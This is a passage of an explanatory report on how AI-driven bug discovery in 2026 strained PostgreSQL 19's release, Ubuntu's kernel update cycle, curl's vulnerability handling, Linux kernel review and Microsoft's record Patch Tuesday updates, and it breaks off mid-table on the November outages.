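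Whether a feature survived did not depend on how many fixes it had needed. REPACK CONCURRENTLY, which reclaims wasted disk space without blocking the people using a table, had needed 28 fixes, more than any other feature on the list, including one for a bug that could lose data. The feature shipped in a reduced form that can run only one operation at a time across a whole database installation. Several developers argued that it was still better than the existing alternatives. SQL/PGQ had needed 17 fixes, mostly for milder bugs, but its remaining problems involved the system catalogs.

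### Commits in 2025 and 2026

As evidence that the workload had grown, Haas cites the number of commits between 8 April and 25 September in each year. New PostgreSQL work goes into the master branch, and each released or forthcoming version has its own branch, so a backported fix counts as a commit in several branches.

| Commits, 8 April to 25 September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
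| Master branch | 1,037 | 1,443 | +39% |
| Coming release (version 18, then 19) | 724 | 1,169 | +61% |
| Previous release (version 17, then 18) | 248 | 433 | +75% |
| Master branch only | 313 | 274 | −12% |

The last row is the first row minus the second, assuming that every commit to the coming release also went into the master branch, which is nearly always true. The result is roughly the amount of work on later versions, which was slightly lower in 2026. All of the growth came from commits that also went into the coming release.

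Subtracting the third row from the second gives the number of commits that went into the coming release but not the previous one, which rose from 476 to 736. Many of these were probably fixes to the new features. Commits that also went into the previous release rose by 185 and mostly fixed bugs that users already had. More than half of the extra repair work was therefore specific to version 19, but most of the rest would have been needed even if version 19 had contained no bugs.

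Haas doubts that anyone working on the project thinks the main cause was committers making more mistakes in 2026. The counts for the previous release are some evidence against that explanation, since careless work on version 19 can't have caused bugs that were already in version 18. Version 18 might have been worse than version 17 was a year earlier, but Haas attributes the rise to the many people using AI models to find and report bugs.

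The commit counts are not a direct test of that explanation, because they don't show who found each bug or how. They also leave out reports that nobody had dealt with yet. A commit can correct a spelling mistake or repair a serious flaw, so the counts are a poor measure of hours worked. Even the fall in work on later versions is uncertain, because the project splits the new release's branch from master during the period counted. Until the split, every commit belongs to both branches, so a later split in 2026 would have reduced the master-only count even if developers' work had not changed.

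Parragi (2026), in *The numbers of Postgres 19*, found that versions 11 to 18 each had between 1,990 and 2,818 commits, while version 19 had 3,787, about a third more than the previous maximum. Patch submissions grew steadily over the same nine versions, from 3,251 to 8,478, so the committers' workload had been rising for years before AI models became good at finding bugs.

Developers in the August discussion had the same impression as Haas. Bruce Momjian asked whether the new features had needed unusually many corrections and whether AI was the reason. Bossart and Amit Kapila thought they were finding more bugs with AI, and Richard Guo had also noticed an unusual number of corrections. None of them gave a count of AI-found bugs. The commit figures and these first-hand accounts make AI the most likely main cause, but they can't show how much of the delay it caused.

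### Forty small fixes

Part of Eisentraut's explanation is that every bug report takes time to handle, however small the fix. Some withdrawn features had deep design faults, but they also had a "long tail" of fairly harmless problems in unusual situations. In earlier years, users would have found these gradually, and developers would have fixed them over the five years the project supports each version. AI-assisted review found them almost at once. A developer could then face about forty reports, and even if each needed only a three-line fix, the overhead of handling them would use up the remaining time.

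If reproducing a bug, agreeing on a fix, reviewing it, testing it and committing it takes half a working day, even for a short fix, forty reports would take 20 working days. There were 26 working days between the third beta, on 13 August, and the 19 September deadline for changes to the fourth. The half-day is an assumption, and several people could share the work, but one developer responsible for one feature would have had little time for anything else. AI can draft the three lines of code, but a committer still has to check them, so it saves only a small part of the half-day.

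The PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items* lists some typical bugs. Two were in a new option that makes certain calculations skip empty values. The option could make a query run forever, and a number inside it could become too large for the space reserved for it. Both bugs came from the same commit, but each had its own entry and fix. Committers had to withdraw the fix for another bug on the list.

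Even a developer with a finished fix may have to wait. Andrey Rachitskiy, who looks for PostgreSQL bugs and tries to fix them, wrote in Haas's discussion that reviewers are usually easy to find but that getting a committer to notice a fix takes more effort. Extra contributors would therefore be of limited help unless some of them became committers.

PostgreSQL's design makes such lists especially long. Eisentraut says that in PostgreSQL "everything works with everything", so users can combine features freely and expect the result to work. A new query command must work with custom data types, deleted columns, partitioned tables, access rules and any combination of these. Nobody can test every combination by hand, but an automated tool guided by an AI model can try many of them and quickly find the ones that fail. Eisentraut concludes that developers should use such tools while building a feature,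 and that the code needs clearer internal boundaries so that each new feature interacts with fewer others.

### Reviewers busy with security

According to Eisentraut, many senior developers who would normally examine new features in the summer spent April to August on security fixes instead. The feature freeze began in April, the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. There was less beta review than usual until the August security update, after which it picked up again. This may also help explain why so many problems came to light late.

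The amount of security work supports this. In *PostgreSQL 19 延期发布背后的开源协作新常态*, published on the Chinese trade site IT168, 李 (2026) reports that the project dealt with 44 security issues from January to September 2026, more than in the previous four years together. The PostgreSQL Global Development Group fixed 28 vulnerabilities in a single update on 13 August. That update skipped version 18.5, which the project decided not to ship after finding that it broke something that used to work. In November the project fixed 52 vulnerabilities, more than in the first nine months of the year.

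Many of these were serious enough to take priority over new features. Le Monde Informatique's *PostgreSQL corrige 52 failles, dont une vieille de 22 ans* (2026) reports that 32 of the November flaws scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. CVE-2026-6460, for example, let someone with an ordinary database account run their own code on the server. Attackers could use flaws like this against existing installations, while bugs in a beta version threatened almost nobody yet.

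Vulnerabilities were still a minority of the bugs fixed in these updates. The August update fixed 28 vulnerabilities and more than 110 other bugs, so about one fix in five was a security fix. In November the share was just over one in four. A security fix may take more work than an ordinary one, since developers have to prepare it in secret and release it for every supported version at once. The project's public figures don't include the hours spent on either kind.

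The timing of the withdrawals also fits Eisentraut's account. Haas opened the discussion of risky features 12 days after the August update, and the first of the five late withdrawals followed two days later. However, the approaching release would have forced decisions at about that time in any year. Parragi had found the partition problems in July, so review of new features had not stopped completely.

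Eisentraut thinks that with more time, perhaps two months, developers could have dealt with the smaller problems. The project instead withdrew features to keep to its schedule. Version 19 ended up shipping nine weeks after the project withdrew FOR PORTION OF, about as much time as Eisentraut had suggested. That time probably would not have saved the feature, because the committers were also preparing the year's largest security update during those weeks.

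### Other reasons for the withdrawals

Eisentraut offers these explanations as personal opinions and expects a different combination to apply to each feature. The first is that the developers' code was not good enough. The partition feature is a plausible example, because the project had already withdrawn it once, from version 17 in August 2024. Its deleted rules and altered values were design faults, and more time over the summer might not have fixed them.

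Coincidence is another possibility, since the project may have attempted several unusually difficult features in the same year. Some also arrived late. Developers committed SQL/PGQ in March, only weeks before the freeze, and another feature on Haas's list, which imports statistics from other databases, on the day of the freeze. Late additions had less time in the main code before beta testing, which would have led to more summer fixes even without AI.

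The project also had no way to release a feature as "experimental". Developers had been considering this for some time, and Eisentraut thinks it would have helped at least some of the withdrawn features. Users who wanted to try one could have switched it on, while others would have known not to depend on it. The label would not have been suitable for every defect, though, because a fault that requires a change to the system catalogs is hard to correct after release, even in an experimental feature.

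Eisentraut rejects the popular explanation that the bugs came from "vibe coding", in which a programmer lets an AI model write code without examining it closely. As far as Eisentraut can tell, most of the affected code is too old for that. PostgreSQL Commitfest's *SQL Property Graph Queries (SQL/PGQ)* (2024) supports this for SQL/PGQ, showing that the patch had been under review since March 2024, two years before it was committed. Developers may have used AI in later revisions, but they had started the work well before vibe coding was practical.

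### Whether later versions will recover

The age of the code is also why Eisentraut expects things to improve. Developers wrote version 19's features to the standard that human reviewers could enforce, and the code was then checked with AI tools to a higher one. For version 20, developers can run the same tools before the freeze, while there is still time to fix what they find. Daniel Gustafsson, who worked on online checksums, made a similar prediction in August. Eisentraut's prediction is conditional on AI review not continuing to improve at its current rate. That is a demanding condition, given how quickly the models have improved since the start of 2025. If the models available in summer 2027 are much better than those developers use before the April freeze, version 20 could have the same problem.

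Haas is not particularly worried about the delay to version 19, which was short and came from concern for quality. Haas worries more about the old code, which contains forty years of bugs that people failed to find and AI models can find. In October, Haas asked how the project would ever catch up and still develop new features, and answered, "Right now, I'm not sure." One of the vulnerabilities fixed in November was 22 years old, so better review of new features would not have prevented it.

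Eisentraut and Haas can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different bugs. Careful checking before the freeze should reduce the number of bugs in each new version, but it will not remove those already in the older code. The number of older bugs is finite, and every fix lowers it unless the fix introduces another bug. The difficulty is that the same committers have to check the new code and fix the old code. Eisentraut had predicted a few months earlier that version 20 might contain only bug fixes. By October several of the withdrawn features were nearly ready for it, though Eisentraut joked that as much work remained as had already been done.

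## Ubuntu, curl and the Linux kernel: new rules for reports and updates

PostgreSQL's developers made time for repairs by withdrawing features and releasing late. Other open-source projects changed how they accept reports or send out fixes. In September 2026 Canonical, which produces the Ubuntu operating system, announced weekly kernel updates. Curl's maintainers had already refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Linux kernel developers kept their usual review process but had far more fixes to review, and some cut back on what they would review.

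### Ubuntu: a new kernel every week

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what each program may do. Ubuntu is a Linux "distribution", meaning that Canonical takes the Linux kernel and many other programs from their upstream projects and ships them as one tested system. A fix in the upstream kernel protects Ubuntu users only after Canonical adds it to Ubuntu's kernel and releases the update.

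Canonical's stable release updates for the Ubuntu kernel include fixes from the upstream project's stable versions, other bug fixes, patches for CVEs and support for new hardware, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. Until August 2023, Canonical prepared these updates in three-week cycles. Canonical's *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement* explains that the cycles overran because urgent CVEs, customers' requests and faulty updates kept interrupting them. Canonical switched to a four-week cycle for routine updates and added two-week cycles for critical and high-severity flaws.

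A routine Ubuntu kernel fix could still take more than ten weeks to be released. *The 2026.06.22 SRU Cycle is started* (2026) gave developers until 17 June to submit changes. Canonical then allowed one week to prepare the kernels and three weeks to test them, and planned to release them in the week of 20 July. A fix that was ready on 18 June missed the deadline by a day and had to wait for the next release, at the end of August, which had a deadline of 29 July.

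Under the new plan, every update goes through the same two-week cycle. *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Canonical spends the first week building the kernels and checking that they start and run, and the second testing them more thoroughly on certified hardware. A new cycle starts every week, so Canonical tests one set of kernels while building the next.

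| | Routine updates, summer 2026 | All updates under the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 week | 1 week, including basic tests |
| Main testing | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Wait for a fix that just meets the deadline | About 5 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| Wait for a fix that just misses it | More than 10 weeks | About 3 weeks |

Canonical still needs more than a week to finish a kernel, even with weekly releases. The new schedule saves time mostly because a fix that misses one deadline waits only a week for the next. It speeds up lower-severity fixes more than critical and high-severity ones, which already had a two-week cycle.

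Some flaws need to be fixed in less than two weeks. In spring 2026 researchers disclosed "Copy Fail", a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Canonical, still working under the old rules, started its next security cycle early, on 3 May, and promised to release the kernels as soon as it had tested them, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). Meanwhile it sent out a small update that switched off the vulnerable part of the kernel. In the forum thread *Ubuntu 26.04 Kernel Security Updates Delay*, a user complained that two other distributions, Debian and Fedora, had already fixed a pair of later flaws.

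Canonical now aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure if a safe one exists, and otherwise to give general advice on hardening the system. Administrators who want the fix within a week can install the kernel after the basic tests, before Canonical has certified it, but they have to deal with anything it breaks themselves. Pogorelec quotes Canonical as explaining that "expedited releases aren't possible while thoroughly testing every release candidate".

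Canonical says it has kept full testing for the finished kernels, and Linuxiac's *Ubuntu Kernels Move to Weekly Releases for Faster CVE Fixes* (2026) describes the plan as faster without less testing. That seems right for urgent security fixes, whose cycle was already two weeks long. For routine updates, though, the time for testing has fallen from three weeks to one. Canonical may run every test it ran before, but a fault that appears only after ten days of use is now more likely to reach customers. Customers must also test and install kernels more often. The outages that followed hurried patching in November, at Microsoft and elsewhere, suggest that this is a real drawback.

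Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* presents the change as a response to "AI-driven CVEs". Canonical's longer explanation, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), adds that the kernel project now assigns its own CVE numbers. The project assigns them to thousands of bugs because it reasons that almost any kernel bug that affects a running system could be a vulnerability. Some of the growth in kernel CVEs therefore comes from a change in labelling. Canonical still has to process every entry because its customers' scanners will flag any it has not fixed.

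### curl: from worthless reports to too many good ones

curl had two different problems with AI, about a year apart. In early July 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's vulnerability reports were "AI slop", meaning text that a model had written and nobody had checked. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. The project was receiving about two reports a week, so it had read roughly fifty in six months to find two or three real flaws.

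curl's first measures were meant to discourage careless reporters. The project threatened to ban them and ridicule them in public, in a warning that mjtsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes. At the end of January 2026 it also stopped paying rewards for reports, which had given people a reason to submit anything that might pass. At the same time it moved its reporting from HackerOne, a site for handling vulnerability reports, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) soon called the move a mistake, and reports went back to HackerOne on 1 March. The rewards did not return.

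AI tools were already producing useful findings by then. At a conference in early 2026, Stenberg described both the low-quality reports and AI tools' ability to find flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By spring the worthless reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg described the new challenge as "much harder: high volume, high quality".

Ending the rewards may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the change. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of other projects, including the text editor Vim and the Node.js programming platform, backed up Stenberg's account. Better models would explain why maintainers of several projects noticed the same change at about the same time.

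In May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working longer hours than ever before, so long that his wife became concerned. Better reports meant more work, because the maintainers could no longer close most of them after just reading them.

curl's June release, version 8.21.0, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl update until then. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) rates four of them medium and 14 low, and traces one back to March 2001. Many people had searched the code after Anthropic's Mythos scan found one flaw there in May. In Stenberg, in *Release presentation*, the release notes acknowledge that vulnerability reports had left the project time for fewer new features than it wanted.

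### The July pause

On 15 June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August, because the maintainers had been under huge pressure for about four months and needed a rest. The HackerOne form closed and the maintainers ignored emailed reports. People could still file ordinary bug reports and propose changes on GitHub, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. Stenberg also delayed the next release, version 8.22.0, by two weeks to 2 September to give the maintainers time for whatever had piled up by August.

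The pause was risky because nobody could report a serious flaw to the project in July, even if attackers had found it too. Stenberg's answer was that the maintainers would read about an emergency in August, or earlier if the reporter bought a support contract. The pause also created a formal difficulty, because curl assigns its own CVE numbers and organisations that do so must respond within 72 hours to some critical flaws. Stenberg judged that the body above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency, but nobody ended up needing one.

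On 3 August, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relief within days. They reviewed waiting feature proposals, worked on neglected code and improved the documentation. Only one vulnerability report reached Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. More proposals and bug reports than usual had accumulated on GitHub, but the maintainers soon got the numbers back to normal. Several other open-source projects took a break too.

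The pause gave the maintainers rest but didn't reduce the number of flaws in curl. Reports waiting to be submitted built up outside the project, where nobody could count them. Stenberg expected a rush of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual because several people would have found the same flaws while waiting. He was also on the security teams of other projects that had not paused, where reports had barely slowed.

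Version 8.22.0 of curl contained nine security fixes and 302 other bug fixes. Stenberg (2026) announced that the next release, 8.23.0, would fix 22 vulnerabilities, more than the June record, and would come out on 14 October instead of at the end of the month. The project moved the date forward because of a single flaw that it had rated high in severity. It had published only two others with that rating since 2021.

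These numbers fit Stenberg's prediction of a rush, though other people may have started new searches in August and September. Stenberg did not say when someone first found the serious flaw, so it is unclear whether the pause delayed the report. If the finder had known about it since early July, the pause left users unprotected for up to a month longer. That possible delay is the strongest argument against another pause, although exhausted maintainers might have taken just as long to respond without one. Stenberg thinks the project will probably take another break.

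A permanent closure would be much harder to justify. Stenberg says that some of the maintainers sell support for curl, which includes providing secure releases, and that customers come to them because of the project's record. curl therefore still accepts reports outside such breaks. Its disclosure policy lets people report flaws below high severity openly on GitHub, which avoids some of the secrecy that slows security work.

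### The Linux kernel: thousands of small fixes

Kernel developers had a different problem, because many people sent them patches as well as reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters the kernel, releases a new version roughly every nine weeks. He accepts new features during a "merge window" of about two weeks, then publishes a release candidate every week. The release candidates should contain fewer changes as the final version approaches.

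Linux kernel updates were often larger than usual in 2026. In an announcement quoted in LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026), Linus Torvalds said he suspected that AI tools were behind a continuing pattern of larger updates that had begun with version 7.0. By August he was calling oversized release candidates a "new normal". TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that he attributed the many late fixes to people reviewing code with AI tools. The tools were finding the bugs, but they had not necessarily written all the fixes.

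Nobody has a reliable count of how many kernel fixes came from AI. When the second release candidate for version 7.3 was also large, Torvalds called AI an easy thing to blame. Constantin (2026) notes in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel already has a tag that could be used to count these fixes properly. The tag would be useful only if developers applied it consistently, and it might still miss human-written fixes for bugs that a model had found.

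The total number of changes to the kernel reflects several causes. Developers made 19,671 commits in the merge window for version 7.4, the most on record, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, reports that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only reason. People expected 7.4 to receive long-term support, which gave developers an incentive to get their work in. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports almost 2,000 CVEs per version, or about 30 a day. The kernel project's broad definition of a vulnerability inflates that number, but maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed".

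AI-prompted patches still go to the people responsible for the relevant part of the kernel, who review them like any others. The maintainers did not set up a separate queue. In November Torvalds decided to stop mentioning AI fixes in his announcements, since "we can just take it for granted". Treating all patches alike is fair to contributors and avoids arguments over who used which tool, but it gives reviewers no quick way to set aside patches that took almost no effort to produce.

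Some reviewers responded by limiting their work. In November Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at the chip designer Arm, announced that he would generally review only code in the areas he maintained, because of the number of AI-generated patch series. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes his estimate that AI-generated patches had gone from appearing weekly to making up "half of what I see in review". Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer stepped down because "AI slop" was taking too much time. Worthless reports to curl had mostly stopped by spring, but the kernel evidently still had a problem with poor patches.

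### Has the flood peaked?

On 8 November Torvalds gave the first hopeful assessment. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on BPF, a part of the kernel that lets users run small programs inside it under strict checks, had told him that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new bug reports. Torvalds said that this "sounds lovely if true" and that the tide might be starting to turn. He also warned readers not to expect the same elsewhere very soon, according to the Hungarian translation of the full announcement in *Megjelent a Linux 7.4-rc2* (lacyc3, 2026).

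The Register went further than Torvalds by reporting this as a sign that the flood of patches had peaked. Starovoitov compared fixes with new reports. If fixes are ahead, BPF's backlog is shrinking, but the number of reports may still be rising. The evidence is also one maintainer's impression of one part of the kernel, without published counts. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) points out that Torvalds did not claim that fixes were ahead across the whole kernel. He said that most other areas had probably not reached that point.

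The number of patches showed little sign of falling over the next few weeks. González (2026), in *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*, reports that Torvalds described the fourth release candidate as enormous, with small corrections everywhere. The fifth, on 29 November, was also larger than normal. Some of its apparent size came from updated tests and the removal of an old driver, but sk (2026), in *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released*, also describes many small fixes to code that runs only when something goes wrong. People rarely encounter these bugs in daily use, and language models are good at finding them.

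However, large release candidates are poor evidence against Starovoitov's view, because their size reflects how many fixes developers have accepted, and that number should be high when they are clearing a backlog. The loss of reviewers is a better reason for doubt. If people like Stoakes review less, patches will wait longer even if the number of new reports levels off. A count of open reports for each part of the kernel would answer the question much better than the size of the weekly candidates. For now, BPF is an encouraging exception.

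### Who pays for the extra work

A Linux Foundation survey suggests that the load is widespread. 李 reports that 69% of maintainers of large open-source projects had seen more contributions because of AI. A quarter of these contributions were slop that people submitted without checking. The other three quarters were not slop, which is consistent with curl's experience that acceptable work can also overwhelm a project.

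The survey also found that AI made maintainers up to 50% more efficient. They most often spent the time they gained on overdue repairs to old code (66%), new features (63%) and learning (58%). Even this best case would not have been enough for curl. Its reports had doubled since 2025, so maintainers working 50% faster would still have needed a third more hours than in 2025 and about three times as many as in 2024.

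Much of the help from AI companies goes towards finding flaws. Anthropic gave open-source projects access to Mythos through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, and its OSS Scanner is free. These tools are useful, but they also create work for maintainers. In the hypothetical project from the first section, checking and fixing required 96 hours a week after reports tripled, and the maintainers had 40. The 56-hour shortfall equals roughly one and a half full-time jobs.

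One argument for asking companies to pay is fairness. Apple has included curl in every version of its Mac operating system since September 2001, and later added curl's library to iOS. According to Stenberg, Apple has never sponsored the project or bought support from it. He acknowledges that Apple is entitled to use curl for free, but the company benefits from repairs that other people make. A large American power company once even asked the maintainers to update a copy of curl's library that another application had installed on its Windows computers. The maintainers could not do this, because only the application's maker could safely replace the copy.

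When one company pays a maintainer to fix a flaw in a shared library, every other user gets the fix too. This is much cheaper than having each company repair its own copy, but the money is hard to raise because a company that pays nothing still gets the fix.

The July pause was a small test of whether companies would pay. Only paying customers could get help with vulnerabilities during it, yet no new company bought a support contract. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected to get any fix for free in August, and a large company can easily take more than two weeks to approve a contract. But if no new company paid during a month without security reports, voluntary contributions are unlikely to cover the work.

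Money might not produce more reviewers quickly, either. Stoakes has an employer and still could not keep up, and PostgreSQL's small group of committers had the same difficulty. It takes years to learn a complicated program well enough to review changes to it, so funding that started in 2026 would do little for that year's backlog. It could still free existing maintainers from other paid work, or pay someone to check reports before they reach the experts.

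Paid support puts other users at a disadvantage. curl's paying customers had help in July when others did not, and they receive advance notice of serious flaws along with the main Linux distributions. Some inequality of this kind is probably necessary to make support contracts worth buying. Paying for maintenance through a shared fund would avoid this inequality, but companies would again have less reason to contribute.

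## Microsoft's October update: 1,413 fixes to install

Microsoft employs people to fix its software, and in autumn 2026 it was fixing flaws much faster than the open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned. This created work for its customers, who have to test and install the fixes. Microsoft releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday. On 13 October 2026 it fixed a record 1,413 flaws, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026).

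Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that at least 78 of the flaws were critical, meaning an attacker could exploit them with little or no action by the user. One critical flaw let an attacker take over a computer with an email that Outlook only had to display in its preview pane. Attackers were already using another flaw, CVE-2026-96951, which could stop Windows from warning people about a dangerous file.

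### The year's updates

| Patch Tuesday, 2026 | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 173 |
| May | more than 137 |
| June | about 200 |
| July | 622 |
| August | probably 300 to 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,093 |

The October update alone fixed more flaws than Microsoft had fixed in any earlier year. The previous annual record was 1,261, in 2020. *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the 2025 total at just over 1,100. Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026 by 10 November, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs on Security, 2026). About two thirds of those fixes came in the last three updates.

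Published counts of the same update differ. Muncaster gives 1,411 flaws for October, 70 of them critical. For July, Hendrix and Faler cite 622, while Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026) gives 570. Some counts probably include flaws that others leave out, such as those in components that Microsoft takes from other companies. Ars Technica also gives about 620 for August, but subtracting the other months from the year's total leaves only 300 to 400. It may have confused August with July.

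The number of critical flaws did not rise with the total. Ars Technica counted 112 in September, and Krebs on Security counted 78 in October and 63 in November. The critical share fell from about 12% in September to 6% in October, although differences in counting may explain part of the drop. Most of the extra work for customers in October came from less serious flaws.

### How much of the increase came from AI

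In April, Microsoft still played down the role of AI. It told the trade magazine CRN that the month's release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, and that it had credited one flaw to an Anthropic researcher using Claude (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*).

A month later, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) gave AI more credit, saying that the company's own staff had found a greater share of the flaws than in earlier months, many of them with AI. It did not credit any single model, and also mentioned better automation and growing participation by outside researchers. MDASH, Microsoft's new AI scanner, had found 16, or about 12%, of the flaws fixed in May, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (2026).

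In July, Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) explained how the company was using MDASH on Windows. The system scans important program files, and models from several families then debate whether each suspected flaw is real. Other tools try to prove the flaws that survive this debate, so engineers receive only the findings most likely to be real. Microsoft has therefore automated much of the checking that Anthropic's outside firms do by hand. It also uses AI to propose fixes and choose tests, but people still review the code.

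Krebs on Security reports that Microsoft credits language models for the large number of flaws found by October, but doesn't say how many the models found. A tenfold increase within a year is hard to explain any other way. Microsoft said in May that it had not changed its criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix, so looser criteria can't explain the growth up to then.

### Why the number of fixes doesn't show the backlog

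A record number of fixes could mean Microsoft is catching up or falling behind, because the Patch Tuesday count doesn't include how many new flaws the company has found. If Microsoft confirmed 1,000 new flaws while preparing the October update, its backlog shrank by 413, but if it confirmed 2,000, the backlog grew by 587.

Richard Boyce, a reader of Krebs on Security, suggested in a comment on the October article that the increase might just reflect more people working on fixes, with enough known flaws to keep them busy for a long time.

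In May and July, Microsoft described how it finds, checks and fixes flaws, but it didn't say how many confirmed flaws are waiting for a patch or how long a typical one waits. It said in May that it expected releases to "continue trending larger for some time". This suggests that it expected to find many more flaws, and it may already have found a good number of them.

Microsoft fixed 23% fewer flaws in its November update than in October's, mostly because the November update came four weeks after the previous one and October's came after five. The weekly rate fell only 3%, from about 283 flaws to 273. A steady rate like this would be expected if engineers were working at full capacity with a backlog, but also if a scanner were finding about 280 flaws a week and Microsoft were fixing them all promptly.

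Microsoft could clear this up by publishing a monthly count of confirmed, unfixed flaws and their ages. Anthropic publishes totals for its open-source findings without revealing where the unpatched flaws are, so the need to keep those locations secret isn't a good reason to withhold a total. Microsoft may have commercial reasons, since a large number would alarm customers even if it was falling. The total would also depend on Microsoft's criteria for requiring a fix, because a confirmed flaw that doesn't meet them may never be fixed.

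### 1,413 fixes in a few packages

Nobody has to install 1,413 separate patches. The flaws are spread across Windows, Office, server programs and programming tools, and most computers run only some of these. Microsoft also bundles the Windows fixes into a cumulative update, a single package that includes fixes from earlier months, so a laptop that missed September's Windows update gets those fixes with October's. An ordinary office laptop might need one package for Windows and a few more for other programs.

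Microsoft also fixes its cloud services continuously, often without customers having to do anything, so customers mostly need to patch their own laptops and servers.

Bundling saves a lot of installation work, but a company that wants the fix for the exploited Windows flaw has to take the other changes in the package too. If one of those changes breaks an important program, uninstalling the package also removes the security fixes.

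The number of installations grows mainly with the number of separate releases. In May, Microsoft warned customers to expect more "out-of-band" updates, which it issues outside the monthly schedule when a flaw can't wait. Customers who use other companies' products have to keep up with those releases too. In the same week as Microsoft's November update, Apple fixed at least nine flaws, Adobe at least 110 and Mozilla almost 100. Google had fixed 213 in its Chrome browser a week earlier.

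### What a company does with the update

Suppose a company has 3,000 laptops and 200 servers. Its staff first need an inventory of the machines and the software on each one. The effort depends on how many products the company uses and how well it keeps its records, so a larger update adds little to this work. Staff also need to read about the flaws, which takes longer when there are more of them. Microsoft publishes information on each flaw and advises customers to use it to build a risk map of their own systems. At two minutes per flaw, reading about all 1,413 would take 47 hours, compared with a little over three hours for the hundred or so fixes in a typical month of 2025. Staff can save most of this time by filtering out the products they don't use.

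The company then tests whether its own programs still work after the update. It can run the same tests however many fixes there are, but the chance of a problem grows with the number of fixes. If each fix had a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking something the company relies on, independently of the others, the chance of at least one problem would be about 5% with 100 fixes and 51% with 1,413. The real risk per fix is unknown, and many of the fixes would not affect this company, but its staff will probably find problems more often. A problem also takes longer to trace when more changes could have caused it.

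Microsoft does some of the testing itself and runs a validation programme for security updates before their release. About two weeks before Patch Tuesday, it also offers customers an optional preview of the coming month's new features and ordinary improvements. The preview doesn't include the security fixes, so customers can't use it to get an early start on security testing, which grew so much in 2026.

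After testing, the company installs the update in stages. It might start with 100 laptops belonging to people in different departments, wait a few days, and then continue with larger groups. Each stage takes about the same time for 1,413 fixes as for 100, unless something goes wrong. Microsoft's Autopatch service can manage the stages automatically and keep a problem from spreading. All the stages must fit into the month before the next update. If the company takes four weeks to reach its last machines, those machines are always about a month behind.

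Many updates require a restart, which is a nuisance on a laptop and can be a serious interruption on a server. The number of restarts depends on the number of packages, not the number of fixes in them. Microsoft can avoid some restarts with "hotpatching", which applies a fix while the computer is running, but only if the customer has already set it up.

If an update causes trouble, the company needs to undo it. Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback tool can reverse one faulty change and leave the rest of the update in place. This largely removes the need to uninstall the whole package, provided someone has identified the faulty change. If that change was a security fix, reversing it exposes the original flaw again.

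A larger update therefore mainly adds to the work of reading, testing and tracing faults, which needs skilled people. Muncaster cites a survey by the security company Socura in which 22% of British security chiefs admitted to calling in sick or booking holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. The survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so it can't show how much of the problem was new.

### The outages of mid-November

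Between 12 and 17 November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. Senator Mark Warner blamed the failures on organisations hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools were finding, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). An official has confirmed this explanation for only one of the five failures.

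| Organisation | Cause given | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Hidden defect in a July update | Possible; the update's purpose is not public |
| FAA, 13 November | Unstable old equipment, at a time of network changes | Suspected |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | Suspected |
| NSA, 17 November | Routine maintenance | Confirmed by the director of national intelligence |
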